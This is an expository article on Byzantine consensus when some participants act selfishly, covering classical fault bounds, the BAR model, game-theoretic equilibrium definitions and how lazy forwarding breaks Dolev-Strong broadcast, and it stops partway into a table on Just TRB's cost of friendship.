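# Byzantine consensus with rational players

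## Agreement among computers that fail, attack or look after themselves

Byzantine consensus is the problem of getting a group of computers to agree on one value, or on one order of events, when some of them may break down or send false messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents it as a story about generals camped around an enemy city who can talk only by messenger and must adopt a common plan, although some of them may be traitors. Protocols that solve the problem now run in aircraft flight controls and in many blockchains.

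Classical work divides the participants, or players, into honest ones, who follow the protocol exactly, and faulty ones, who do not. At most f of the n players are faulty. This division suits a rack of machines with a single owner better than a network of strangers, where the owner of a machine may alter its software to save bandwidth or earn more. A rational player departs from the protocol exactly when doing so benefits it. Research on consensus with rational players examines which of the classical guarantees still hold.

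### Three versions of the problem

In consensus proper, every player starts with an input of its own and must end with an output. Roughgarden (2021), in *The Partially Synchronous Model, 33%, and the CAP Principle*, sets three conditions:

- Termination: every honest player eventually stops with some output.
- Agreement: all honest players have the same output.
- Validity: if all honest players started with the same value, they output that value.

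Consensus requires players to agree on one output, as when flight computers, each with its own altitude reading, must settle on a single figure. Without validity, the problem would be trivial, since the players could ignore their inputs and always output 0.

In terminating reliable broadcast, one player, the leader, has a value to send to the others. For example, a radar unit must give every control computer the same reading, even if the radar is faulty. Lamport and his colleagues point out that running one wire from the radar to all the computers does not solve this, because a faulty unit can send a marginal signal that some computers read as 0 and others as 1. In *BAR Primer*, Clement, Li and colleagues require four properties of the non-Byzantine players. If the leader is non-Byzantine, none of them delivers a value other than the leader's (validity). Each delivers at most one value, which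 is either one the leader sent or "sender faulty" (integrity). No two deliver different values (agreement), and each eventually delivers a value (termination).

State machine replication means running one service on many computers by having them agree on the order of every command. Clients send commands, each player keeps an append-only list of them, and all players execute the list from the top. Suppose an account holds 100 dollars and two requests to withdraw 80 arrive at nearly the same moment. Every copy of the ledger must honour the same request. Blockchains need this form of agreement, as Roughgarden explains in *Solving SMR with Crash Faults and Synchrony*. A group that can broadcast can also replicate a service by broadcasting repeatedly, with a new leader each time.

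A protocol's functionality is the list of properties it must deliver, which are of two kinds. Safety properties, such as agreement, require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties, such as termination, require that something good eventually happens. A bank loses safety if its copies pay out both withdrawals, and liveness if they never pay out either.

### Faults, signatures and delays

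The mildest fault is a crash, in which the player works correctly up to some moment and then stops for good. A Byzantine player may do anything, including telling different things to different players. Much depends on whether players can sign their messages with a mark that everybody can check and nobody else can forge.

If messages are unsigned, a traitorous commander can make two loyal lieutenants act differently. The commander sends each lieutenant an order, and the lieutenants tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 2 may be lying, or the commander may have given two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, since the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if he really did receive "retreat".

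Adding a fourth general solves this problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three reports he holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, every loyal lieutenant holds two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same result. This works even if he sent three different orders, because they retreat by default when there is no majority. Signatures solve the problem with only three generals. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, both lieutenants can see that he is a traitor and apply the same fixed rule. Lamport and colleagues proved that signed messages let the loyal generals cope with any number of traitors.

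Their proof relies on a general being able to tell when a message is missing. This is possible in a synchronous network, where every message arrives within a known time limit, so a missing message must be due to a fault. In an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually, but there is no limit on the delay, so the other players can't tell a slow player from a crashed one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one player may crash.

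Real networks fall between the synchronous and asynchronous models. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines this middle ground in two ways. Either a bound on message delays exists but is unknown, or the bound is known but holds only after some unknown time. The second definition describes an internet that suffers outages and attacks of unpredictable but finite length. Designers usually require safety at all times, but liveness only once the network has recovered.

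The number of players that a deterministic protocol needs in order to tolerate f faults depends on both the fault and the network, as the results that Dwork and colleagues collected and extended show:

| Fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number of faults | n ≥ 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number of faults (broadcast) | n ≥ 3f + 1 | impossible |
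| Byzantine, without signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 | impossible |

The one-third limit arises in two settings for unrelated reasons. Under synchrony, it exists because the generals cannot prove who said what, so signatures remove it. Signatures make no difference under partial synchrony, where the limit comes from delay.

### Why more than two thirds must be sound

Most protocols for partial synchrony decide on a value once a quorum of q players has voted for it. Since f of the n players may stay silent for ever, a protocol that needs more than n − f votes may never decide, so q can be at most n − f. A quorum for 0 and a quorum for 1 share at least 2q − n players. If all the shared players were Byzantine, they could vote both ways and both values would pass. The overlap must therefore contain at least f + 1 players, so that at least one of them is honest and votes only once. With the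 largest possible quorum, q = n − f, this requires 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1.

With four players and one traitor, the quorum is three. Any two groups of three share at least two players, and at most one of those is the traitor. With three players and one traitor, the quorum can be no more than two. Two groups of two may share only one player, who may be the traitor.

Counting votes proves the result only for protocols that use voting, but Roughgarden gives an argument that covers every protocol. It has three players, Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice starts with 1, Carol starts with 0, and Bob is Byzantine. The network delays all messages between Alice and Carol. Bob behaves towards Alice like an honest player who started with 1 and has heard nothing from Carol, and towards Carol like an honest player who started with 0 and has heard nothing from Alice.

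Alice cannot rule out that Bob is honest and Carol is faulty. In that case, she must decide without Carol by some time T₁ to satisfy termination, and she must decide 1 to satisfy validity, so she does. Carol reasons the same way about a silent Alice and decides 0 by some time T₂. If the network delays the messages between them until after both times, the result is a fork, in which two honest players have decided differently. For larger groups, Dwork et al. split the players into three blocks of at most f each, and each block takes the role of one of the three players.

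Signatures do not stop Bob because he never forges anything. But if he signed what he told Alice and Carol, they will hold two conflicting messages in his name once the network recovers, and anyone can check that he cheated. This is too late to prevent the fork, but it may still be possible to punish Bob.

### What a selfish player wants

Alice and Carol in that proof do whatever the protocol prescribes. Game theory drops this assumption and asks what each player would choose. A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and a protocol prescribes one strategy to each player. Any other strategy is a deviation. Utility is a number that measures how well a player fares; Clement and colleagues compute it as the benefit a player draws from the outcome minus the cost of the messages it sends. A set of strategies σ, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by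 deviating alone. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative strategy φ,

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(φ, σ₋ᵢ),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i.

In an invented example, two players, A and B, are each assigned to relay a message to the rest of the network. Each player gains 4 if the message gets through and loses 1 for relaying it. One relay is enough, but the protocol tells both to relay in case one of them fails. Each cell gives A's utility, then B's.

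| | B relays | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A relays** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both obey, each gets 3. But A can raise its utility to 4 by leaving the work to B, so both obeying is not an equilibrium. The equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice are the two cells where exactly one player relays. The protocol doesn't specify which player should relay, and if each leaves the job to the other, the message is lost and both get 0.

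A fine of 2 for skipping makes obedience an equilibrium, because a player who skips while the other relays now gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by obeying. The fine is hard to collect because skipping, unlike Bob's kind of lying, leaves no signed evidence. A message that A never sent looks to everyone else like one that the network delayed, and if B complains, a third player cannot tell whether A skipped or B is making it up.

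### Three kinds of player

Martin, Aiyer and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, proposed a model that covers both Byzantine and self-interested behaviour. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic players are the honest ones, who follow the protocol even when they would gain by deviating. Rational players maximise a utility known to the designer, which weighs the benefit of the service against costs such as bandwidth, storage and the threat of sanctions. If deviating would give them the same utility, they are assumed to follow the protocol, because deviating takes some effort. All other players are Byzantine, from misconfigured machines to saboteurs who value harm. A saboteur may also maximise a utility, but still counts as Byzantine because the designer does not know what that utility is. The model also counts rational players who collude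 as Byzantine.

The application was a cooperative backup service, in which people store copies of one another's files. One intended user group was a dormitory of 500 students. The classical model cannot handle selfishness there by counting every selfish student as Byzantine, because too many students might be selfish. With n = 500, the bound n ≥ 3f + 1 allows 166 faults. Hardware failures might never come near that number, but selfish deviations are not independent. A modified program that saves disk space for one student would do the same for every other student, and Clement and colleagues remark that installing one takes a few mouse clicks. Once 167 students have done so, the classical theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

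The opposite simplification is to treat all players as rational and look for a Nash equilibrium. But an equilibrium only ensures that no player gains by deviating while all the others follow their strategies, and a broken machine can't be relied on to do so. In the relay example, "A skips, B relays" is an equilibrium that gives A the best result in the table. If B's network card fails, the message is lost and A gets 0. A's relay, which seemed wasteful to a rational A, would have protected against this failure. Martin and colleagues point out more generally that a single broken node may defeat a design that allows only for selfishness.

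Their own replicated service does not rely on altruistic players. It tolerates up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine players and assumes the rest are rational. This is a cautious assumption about motives, but the service also assumes that a trusted authority controls who may join, so that one person cannot enter under several names, and that the designer has specified the utility function correctly. A player who cares about something the designer left out, such as reading a neighbour's files, counts as Byzantine and therefore toward the (n − 2)/3 limit.

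*Rationality-proof consensus* (Martin and Jung, 2018) extended the argument to blockchains, where designers had often assumed that every non-malicious user follows the rules blindly. If some players are rational, a protocol must keep its guarantees and also be an equilibrium, so that following it is each selfish player's best choice even when up to f others behave arbitrarily. Whether this is possible depends on what the players want, how many of them act together and what evidence a deviation leaves behind.

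## A protocol must do its job and be an equilibrium

Clement, Napper and colleagues, in *A Theory of BAR Games*, put both demands into one definition. A strategy profile σ, which gives each player one strategy, determines the result, which is what the players decide, and the trace, which is the complete record of the messages they sent. A player's benefit depends on the result and its costs on the trace. The profile σ implements a functionality F if two conditions hold:

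- Playing σ yields F.
- σ is incentive-compatible: for every rational player i, playing σᵢ maximises uᵢ.

Whether a strategy maximises uᵢ depends on what i expects everyone else to do. Clement and colleagues use Nash equilibrium, so i expects the other non-Byzantine players to follow σ. It can't predict what the Byzantine players will do, and Clement and colleagues assume that it rates each strategy by the lowest utility that could result, whoever the Byzantine players are and whatever they do. The same definition also allows other assumptions. For example, a player who knows how likely the various faults are could rate each strategy by its average utility over them.

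Martin and Jung present the definition as a recipe. The designer lists what rational players count as costs and benefits, proves that no player gains by deviating alone, and then proves that the protocol does its job if the rational players obey it. The first proof justifies the assumption in the second, so an omission from the list can undermine both. A longer list covers more people, but it also includes more reasons to deviate, so the protocol has to be stronger and the proof longer. In one of their examples, a blockchain pays its members for producing blocks. Each newcomer reduces the existing members' income, so members who care about income will leave requests to join out of their blocks.

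### Adding the network to the game

Under partial synchrony, the result also depends on when messages arrive, which the players do not control. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) models the network as an extra participant called the scheduler. The scheduler repeatedly picks a player and decides which of the messages in transit to that player arrive now, and then the player moves. It must deliver every message within some bound that the players do not know, and it must eventually give everyone who is still playing another turn. A player sees only its own local state: its input, the messages it has received and sent, and its past moves. It cannot distinguish two histories that leave it in the same state, just as Alice could not tell a crashed Carol from a delayed one.

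In this setting, a protocol is a recommended joint strategy whose outcome satisfies F for every strategy of the scheduler. The corresponding game consists of all possible deviations from the protocol. *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) writes out such a game in full and also requires the equilibrium condition to hold for every strategy of the scheduler. A protocol is therefore disqualified if a deviation benefits whoever makes it under even one pattern of delays.

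### Neither condition implies the other

A protocol can be an equilibrium and still achieve nothing. *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2019) analyses a committee that votes on blocks. In each round, one member proposes a block, and the committee accepts it if at least ν members vote for it. A member can check whether the block is valid, at a cost, and can send a vote, at a smaller cost. If the committee accepts the block, everyone who voted earns a reward. If the accepted block is invalid, every rational member suffers a loss larger than the reward. Byzantine members propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid ones.

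Suppose there are ten members, three of them Byzantine, and a block needs six votes. In this invented example, a vote costs 1, a check costs 2 and the reward is 5. If none of the seven rational members ever checks or votes, each gets 0. A rational member who alone votes for a valid block loses 1, because the block is still five votes short. Checking first raises the loss to 3. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for no rational member to check or vote. Validity holds, since three Byzantine votes are too few to get an invalid block accepted, but termination fails because the committee never accepts any block. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues proved that this equilibrium exists whenever there are fewer than ν Byzantine members and the rational members could reach ν.

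In the earlier relay example, silence was not an equilibrium because one relay was enough to get the message through. Lowering ν to 1 would also stop silence from being an equilibrium here, but then a single Byzantine vote could get an invalid block accepted.

A protocol can also do its job and still give players a reason to deviate. *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* (Bei, Chen and Zhang, 2012) gives an example based on a standard protocol for synchronous networks with crashes. In every round, each player sends the others all the values it has heard so far. After n − 1 rounds, it decides on the smallest. Suppose there are three players. Player 1 proposes 1, Player 2 proposes 2 and Player 3 proposes 3, and each wants its own value chosen.

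If Player 1 crashes in the first round after its message has reached only Player 2, the protocol requires Player 2 to pass on the 1, and both survivors decide 1. Player 2 can do better by leaving the 1 out of its message to Player 3. If Player 2 then receives nothing from Player 1 and no 1 from Player 3 in the second round, it knows that Player 3 has not seen the 1. Player 2 can safely decide 2, and Player 3 will do the same. In all other cases, Player 2 decides as the protocol prescribes, so the players always agree.

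But Player 3 may try the same trick if it prefers 2 to 1. Suppose Player 1 reaches both of the others in the first round, then crashes in the second after reaching only Player 2. Players 2 and 3 both withhold the 1. Player 2 decides 1 because it has heard from Player 1 again. Player 3 has not heard from Player 1 again, so it wrongly concludes that Player 2 never knew about the 1 and decides 2. Agreement fails because both players deviated, though either deviation alone would have been harmless. A classic broadcast protocol by Dolev and Strong has a similar weakness when sending messages lowers a player's payoff, because each player can gain by forwarding fewer of them.

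### What the definition leaves open

The first condition guarantees F only if the rational players follow σ. A player may still deviate, by mistake or because the designer misjudged its utility. If more players deviate than the protocol can tolerate as Byzantine, the definition gives no guarantee.

Some designs make safety independent of incentives. Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026), in *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, consider a blockchain with 3f + 1 voters, of whom f are Byzantine and the rest are rational and may collude or take bribes. Users of the ledger forward every certified block to a set of storage servers, then wait long enough to receive any conflicting block. A user who sees two conflicting ledgers accepts neither. If the network is synchronous and at least one server is honest and always online, no two honest users ever accept conflicting ledgers, whatever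 the voters do. Incentives matter only for liveness. They discourage voters from leaving out transactions and from certifying conflicting blocks, since a conflict would make users stop accepting new blocks for good.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh get a similar separation under partial synchrony by using larger quorums. They take n = 5f + 1 players and add a final round of voting that needs 4f + 1 matching votes. Any two such quorums share at least 2(4f + 1) − (5f + 1) = 3f + 1 players, so a coalition of 3f cannot cause a fork, whatever its members want. The coalition can still prevent a decision by staying silent.

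The definition also allows the same game to have other equilibria. The voting committee has a good equilibrium if the reward and the loss from an invalid block are both large enough. With the same ten members, Members 1 to 8 check each block and vote only if it is valid, while Members 9 and 10 vote without checking. An invalid block then gets at most five votes, three from the Byzantine members and two unchecked. Each checker has a reason to check, because voting blindly might supply the sixth vote. A valid block gets all seven rational votes. A designer who recommends this profile satisfies both conditions, but silence is still an equilibrium, because a member who expects the others to stay silent will stay silent too. Protocols that pay players to betray a coalition also have more than one equilibrium.

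Finally, an equilibrium may depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) proposes a protocol in which a player who notices an inconsistency decides on a special value, ⊥, which rules out consensus. All players prefer any consensus to none, so the prospect of ⊥ deters them from cheating. But a player who carries out the threat also hurts itself, so it might prefer to ignore the inconsistency. Nash equilibrium does not exclude such empty threats, because no player has to carry one out unless another deviates.

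A stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, requires each player's strategy to be a best response at every point in the game, including points that the players never reach if they all follow the protocol. Halpern and Vilaça meet this standard by making small changes to their protocol and assuming that a player who detects a deviation believes the deviator has already decided ⊥. If so, consensus is already lost, and the player loses nothing by carrying out the threat. The threat's credibility depends on this belief, which is odd because the deviator probably cheated to get its own value chosen.

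### Should consensus survive a deviation?

Bei and colleagues use a different definition. A group of colluding players can manipulate a protocol if it has a joint deviation that preserves consensus for every pattern of crashes and every combination of preferences, and that gives some member a better outcome in at least one case. A protocol is resilient if it solves consensus and no group up to a given size can manipulate it. Player 2's trick counts as a manipulation because it never endangers consensus on its own and sometimes gives player 2 a better outcome.

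Halpern and Vilaça call the first requirement "unreasonably strong", because it excludes deviations that a rational player might well try. Suppose a protocol tolerates f crashes, and a player pretends to crash to improve the chance that its own value is chosen. If f other players actually crash, some player will count f + 1 crashes, conclude that something is wrong and abort. Bei and colleagues would not count this deviation, since it can destroy consensus, but a rational player may think it worth the risk.

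Suppose, for illustration, that the player values its own choice at 10, someone else's at 6 and no consensus at 0. Pretending to crash raises the chance of its own value by five percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × (10 − 6) = 0.2. If the chance that f others crash is one in a thousand, the expected loss is at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so the player should pretend.

Bei and colleagues avoid this conclusion by setting the utility of failed consensus at minus infinity, so that even a tiny chance of failure outweighs any gain. They have in mind disasters such as two copies of a database no longer matching, which may bring down the whole system. This is a reasonable way to model a player with a large stake in the system. Taken literally, though, it means that a player who sees any chance of a software bug breaking consensus can't choose between strategies, because they all have an expected utility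 of minus infinity.

Because a deviation must meet this strict requirement to count, the protocol has fewer deviations to withstand and is easier to design. Bei and colleagues prove that without the requirement, no protocol can resist even one rational player if one other player may crash and there are at least three possible values. The proof finds a single message whose loss would change which player's value wins. The player who receives that message can pretend it never arrived. Under the requirement, this lie does not count, since the sender may be alive and its later messages may expose the lie. Halpern and Vilaça found another impossibility, which they avoided by assuming that players know only how likely the various crashes are.

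Bei and colleagues acknowledge that, under this requirement, a protocol that is resilient when up to f players may crash can stop being resilient when fewer may crash. Only deviations that are sure to preserve consensus count, and more deviations qualify when fewer crash patterns are possible.

### Honest players against one rational adversary

*Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, by Groce, Katz and colleagues, divides the players differently. A single rational adversary controls up to t players, so t here counts selfish players instead of Byzantine ones. The other players are honest and must agree on a bit. The adversary cares only about their output, and gets u₀ if they agree on 0, u₁ if they agree on 1 and u₂ if they disagree. Since only the adversary makes choices, an equilibrium is a strategy that maximises its utility. A protocol is secure if, whatever the honest players'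 inputs, one of the adversary's best strategies never violates agreement or validity.

The adversary may deviate, as long as the deviation it prefers most does no harm. Any protocol that tolerates t Byzantine players is therefore also secure in this sense, because it withstands every deviation. Tolerating t Byzantine players is not enough to meet the two-part definition, because under that definition there may be no honest players to rely on.

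Classical consensus is impossible if half the players or more may be faulty, even with a broadcast channel on which everyone hears the same thing. Suppose half the players start with 0, half start with 1, and all of them follow the protocol. The second half can't rule out that the first half is corrupt and pretending to have started with 0. Validity would then require the second half to output 1, so it does. By the same reasoning, the first half outputs 0, so the players disagree even though none of them is faulty.

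This argument assumes that corrupt players might pretend to hold either value, which a rational adversary may not want to do. Suppose the designer knows that the adversary likes disagreement best and agreement on 0 least, so that u₂ > u₁ > u₀. All players broadcast their inputs. If the broadcast values are all the same, everyone outputs that value, and otherwise everyone outputs 0. The broadcast channel rules out disagreement. If the honest players all hold 1, the adversary could change the output to 0 by announcing a 0, but it likes that outcome least, so it announces 1. If they all hold 0, the output is 0 whatever the adversary does. The protocol is therefore secure for any t < n.

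Groce and colleagues proved the same bound for every possible order of preferences, without assuming a broadcast channel, provided the designer knows the order. In case of a mismatch, the players always output the bit the adversary likes less. If the adversary likes disagreement most, the players also use a procedure called detectable broadcast, which either works or makes all the honest players abort. They treat an abort as a mismatch, so the adversary gains nothing by causing one.

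The results are weaker if the designer knows only how the adversary ranks disagreement:

| What the designer knows | Consensus possible for | Broadcast possible for |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary's full order of preferences | t < n | t < n |
| Only that it likes disagreement best | t < n/3 | t < n/3 |
| Only that it likes disagreement least | t < n/2 | t < n |

The second row is the classical bound for unsigned messages. In the third row, broadcast is trivial. The sender tells everyone its value, and each player outputs what it hears. A corrupt sender could send different values, but that would cause the disagreement it wants to avoid. Consensus is harder because the designer does not know which bit to use as the punishment. If the protocol turns an even split into 0, an adversary who prefers 0 and controls half the players can override honest players who all hold 1 by having its own players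 claim to hold 0.

The better bounds therefore depend on knowing the adversary's preferences accurately. If the designer gets the order of u₀ and u₁ wrong, the intended punishment is the outcome the adversary wants, and one corrupt player can overturn a unanimous honest vote by announcing the other bit. Groce and colleagues show that a broadcast protocol can be secure on its own and still fail as part of a consensus protocol, because the adversary may accept a bad result in one broadcast to get a better final outcome.

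### Four assumptions about utility

A protocol can be an equilibrium under one utility function but not under another. Clement and colleagues found that Dolev and Strong's broadcast protocol is an equilibrium if sending messages doesn't reduce a player's utility, even when players can deviate in coalitions. Most results about rational consensus depend on one or more of four assumptions.

The mildest assumption is that players always prefer agreement to disagreement, which Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli call solution preference. It suits people who depend on the service themselves, such as students who need their backups to work. Under it, no rational player tries to break agreement, though several may still break it by accident, as Players 2 and 3 do.

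The second assumption is that the work of taking part lowers a player's utility. In Clement and colleagues' broadcast game, each message a player sends lowers its utility in proportion to the message's length. A player benefits from a broadcast only if agreement, integrity and termination all hold, and the leader may benefit more if the others deliver its value. In Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues' model, checking blocks also lowers utility. In both cases, players are tempted to leave the work to others.

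Third, players may care which value is chosen. Halpern and Vilaça assume that each player likes consensus on its own value best, consensus on another value less, and no consensus least. They also assume that sending messages does not lower a player's utility. A player then has no reason to save effort, but it may lie about its input, hide what it has heard or pretend to crash.

The last assumption, that players can profit from a fork, reverses the first. A coalition that gets two groups of honest players to accept different ledgers can spend the same money once in each. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh give a rational player 1 if consensus succeeds. If the coalition instead creates *a* conflicting branches, each of the *m* rational players who share the proceeds gets (*a* − 1)*G*/*m*, where *G* is the gain from each extra branch. With *G* = 1,000 and ten players sharing, a fork into two branches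 pays each of them 100, compared with 1 for consensus. A player may also earn a reward for exposing the fraud, or lose its deposit if a proof of fraud names it. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli maximize the incentive to fork by assuming that Byzantine members of the coalition give their share to the rational ones.

Avarikioti and colleagues define a voter's utility as its rewards and bribes, plus its share of any double-spent money, minus any deposit it loses. They point out that in a service that runs indefinitely, the gain from double spending has no limit, so a fixed deposit may not be enough to deter it. In their design, honest users never accept conflicting ledgers, so the gain from double spending is always zero and bribes are the main temptation.

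## A correct broadcast protocol that selfish players break

Researchers had claimed that selfish players could break classical fault-tolerant protocols, but Clement and colleagues noted in *BAR Primer* that nobody had documented a case. They gave a full example using the broadcast protocol that Dolev and Strong published in 1983. In a synchronous network with signatures, this protocol withstands any number of Byzantine players, but it can fail if the other players try to send fewer messages.

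### Signatures that count the rounds

The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) introduces the protocol through a simpler one that does not work. In round 1, the leader signs its value and sends it to everyone. In round 2, everyone forwards what they received. Each player then outputs the leader's signed value if they have seen exactly one, and a default value otherwise.

If the leader signs two different values in round 1, the players detect this when they forward what they received. But a Byzantine leader can stay silent in round 1 and send its value to a single player in round 2. That player outputs the value but has no round left to tell the others, so they output the default.

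With one Byzantine player, the cure is to accept a value in round 2 only if it carries two signatures, the leader's and somebody else's. At least one of the two signers is then honest and has sent the value to everyone. Dolev and Strong's protocol extends this idea to f Byzantine players and f + 1 rounds:

- In round 1, the leader signs its value and sends it to all the others.
- In each later round, a player who accepted a new value in the round before adds its own signature and sends the value to everyone who has not yet signed it.
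- A player accepts a value in round i only if it carries the signatures of i different players, starting with the leader's.
- After round f + 1, a player who has accepted exactly one value delivers it. All others deliver "sender faulty".

No player forwards more than two values, because two values with the leader's signature already prove that the leader cheated.

If an honest player accepts a value before the last round, it forwards the value, and everyone has it one round later. If it accepts the value in the last round, the message carries f + 1 signatures. At most f of the signers are Byzantine, so at least one is honest and sent the value to everyone when it signed. Either way, all honest players deliver the same value, or all deliver "sender faulty".

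The proof depends on players rejecting a message that has too few signatures for its round. Otherwise, the Byzantine players could collect f signatures among themselves and release the message at the last moment. Decentralized Thoughts notes that Lamport and colleagues had already published a very similar protocol, but apparently without stating this rule explicitly.

### The broadcast as a repeated game

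Clement and colleagues repeat the broadcast forever, with the players taking turns to lead. Let D be a player's benefit from a broadcast in which integrity, agreement and termination hold, L the leader's extra benefit if the others also deliver its value, and γ the cost of sending an ordinary message. Players again judge each strategy by its worst case, but their utility is now their long-run average gain per broadcast. Each player leads once every n broadcasts, so costs and benefits are convenient to count over a cycle of n.

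If the leader is honest, everybody has the leader's value after round 1. In round 2, every follower still sends the value to all the other followers, who already have it. With n = 10 and f = 2, the leader sends 9 messages and each follower sends 8. The followers' copies are useful only if the leader is faulty, and a follower can't tell in round 2 whether it is.

Under the lazy strategy, a player with a new value to forward sends it to only f + 1 − s players, where s is the number of players whose signatures it has seen on that value. In the last round, it forwards in full, as the protocol prescribes. With n = 10 and f = 2, a lazy leader has seen no other signatures and sends 3 messages instead of 9. A lazy follower has seen the leader's signature and sends 2 instead of 8. If two of the ten players are Byzantine, a cycle contains eight broadcasts with honest leaders. An obedient player sends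 9 + 7 × 8 = 65 messages in those eight, and a lazy one sends 3 + 7 × 2 = 17.

### One lazy player does no harm

Suppose one player is lazy and all other non-Byzantine players obey. The lazy player's value has s signatures, and there are two cases.

If any of the signers is honest, it has already sent the value to everyone, so the lazy player's copies make no difference.

If all s signers are Byzantine, at most f − s other players are Byzantine. The lazy player sends the value to f + 1 − s players, so at least one of them is honest. That player obeys the protocol and sends the value to everyone in the next round. There is always a next round, because the lazy player leaves players out only before the last round.

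All four properties of the broadcast therefore still hold, and the lazy player gets the same benefit as before while passing its work to somebody else. It does less work whenever the leader is honest, provided n > f + 2, and no more in the worst case when the leader is Byzantine, so the protocol is not a Nash equilibrium.

### What happens when everyone is lazy

The argument relied on an obedient player to complete the broadcast. Suppose instead that there are ten players and none is obedient. Players 1 and 2 are Byzantine and never forward anything. The other eight are lazy, and each chooses the lowest-numbered recipients it can. Player 5 is the leader.

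1. Player 5 signs its value and sends it to Players 1, 2 and 3.
2. Player 3 has seen one signature, so it sends the value to two more players. It chooses Players 1 and 2.
3. Nobody accepted a new value in round 2, so nobody sends anything in the last round.

Players 3 and 5 deliver the value. The other six non-Byzantine players have heard nothing and deliver "sender faulty", although the leader was honest. Player 5 reached one honest player, Player 3, as the lazy strategy guarantees, but Player 3 was also relying on someone else to spread the value.

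These habits let the two Byzantine players make every broadcast fail. When Player 1 leads, for example, it can send its value only to Players 3 and 4, who forward it to each other and to Player 2. Clement and colleagues prove in general that agreement can fail in every broadcast if f is at least 2 and n > f + 2. If the lazy players in this example choose their recipients at random instead, and the Byzantine players stay silent, agreement still fails in about 1.3% of the broadcasts that an honest player leads.

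Clement and colleagues conclude that all rational players will adopt the lazy strategy, but their theorem shows only that a player gains by being lazy while the others obey. If everybody is lazy, every broadcast fails, so a player loses utility by sending messages and gets nothing in return. It would do better to send none. Universal laziness is therefore not an equilibrium in this example either, and the theory does not predict which strategies the players will settle on.

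### Just TRB: making silence visible

The lazy strategy works because the other players cannot tell a shirking player from one with nothing new to forward, each skipped message saves the player money, and shirking has no later consequences. Clement and colleagues designed Just TRB (terminating reliable broadcast) to change all three conditions. It keeps the f + 1 rounds and the rule for delivering a value, but adds obligations between each pair of players.

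All players start as friends. In every broadcast, each player must send each friend exactly two value messages. If it has fewer than two real values to send, it sends dummy messages in the last round to bring the total to two. In a synchronous network, a missing message then proves to the recipient that the sender deviated.

Sending a dummy uses as much bandwidth as sending a real value, so a player saves nothing by pretending to have no value to forward. An earlier repair in *BAR Games* (Clement, Napper and colleagues, 2006) makes the dummy one bit longer than the longest real value, so that forwarding a real value uses strictly less bandwidth.

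A player that receives less than it should from a friend shuns that friend, meaning it never sends the friend another message. A player that everyone shuns no longer learns what the leaders sent.

Shunning alone may not be enough, because a player may be willing to be shunned by one other player. Suppose n = 4, f = 1, D = 5γ and L = 12γ. Player 1 stops sending messages to Player 2, who then shuns Player 1. Player 1 saves two messages per broadcast, or 8γ per cycle, and still learns Player 2's values from Player 3.

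The risk is that Player 4 is Byzantine and sends its value only to Player 1 when it leads. Player 1 then forwards the value to Player 3 in the last round but not to Player 2, so Player 2 delivers "sender faulty" and agreement fails. *BAR Games* describes the same failure with three players and relies on it as the deterrent. But Player 4 leads only once per cycle, so Player 1 loses only 5γ from the failure, less than the 8γ it saves.

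Just TRB removes the saving. If a leader sends a player no value in round 1, that leader becomes the player's enemy. The player must then send a penance message to each of its friends at the end of the broadcast, and again every time that enemy leads. The penance contains only padding, and the recipients check its length. Any friend who doesn't receive it shuns the player too. When Player 2 shuns Player 1, Player 2 also sends Player 1 no value whenever Player 2 leads, so Player 1 must send penance to Players 3 and 4 once per cycle.

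### The cost of friendship

The penance must be large enough to cancel what a player saves by losing a friend. Let κ(y) be the cost of one penance message for a player with y enemies. Clement and colleagues set κ(0) = 0 and, for y from 1 to n − 2,

κ(y) = [(n − y)(y − 1)κ(y − 1) + 2nγ] / [y(n − y − 1)].

The numerator is the amount a player saves per cycle when one more friend becomes an enemy. The player no longer sends the old penance messages, which went to n − y friends on behalf of y − 1 enemies, or the 2n value messages to the lost friend. The denominator is the number of new penance messages it must send, one to each of the n − y − 1 remaining friends whenever one of the y enemies leads. The player therefore sends exactly as much in new penance as it saved.

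The recursion has a simple solution, κ(y) = 2nγ/(n − 1 − y), if every other player is either a friend or an enemy. Each time an enemy leads, the player's penance totals 2nγ, the amount the player saves in a cycle by sending that enemy no value messages.

A player with x friends and y enemies pays a total per cycle of

C(x, y) = x(y·κ(y) + 2nγ),

which Clement and colleagues call the cost of friendship. With n = 4, the recursion gives κ(1) = 8γ/2 = 4γ. A player with two friends and one enemy sends each friend eight value messages and one penance message, so C(2, 1) = 2(4γ + 8γ) = 24γ. The other cases work out as follows:

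| Friends | Enemies | Value messages | Penance | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
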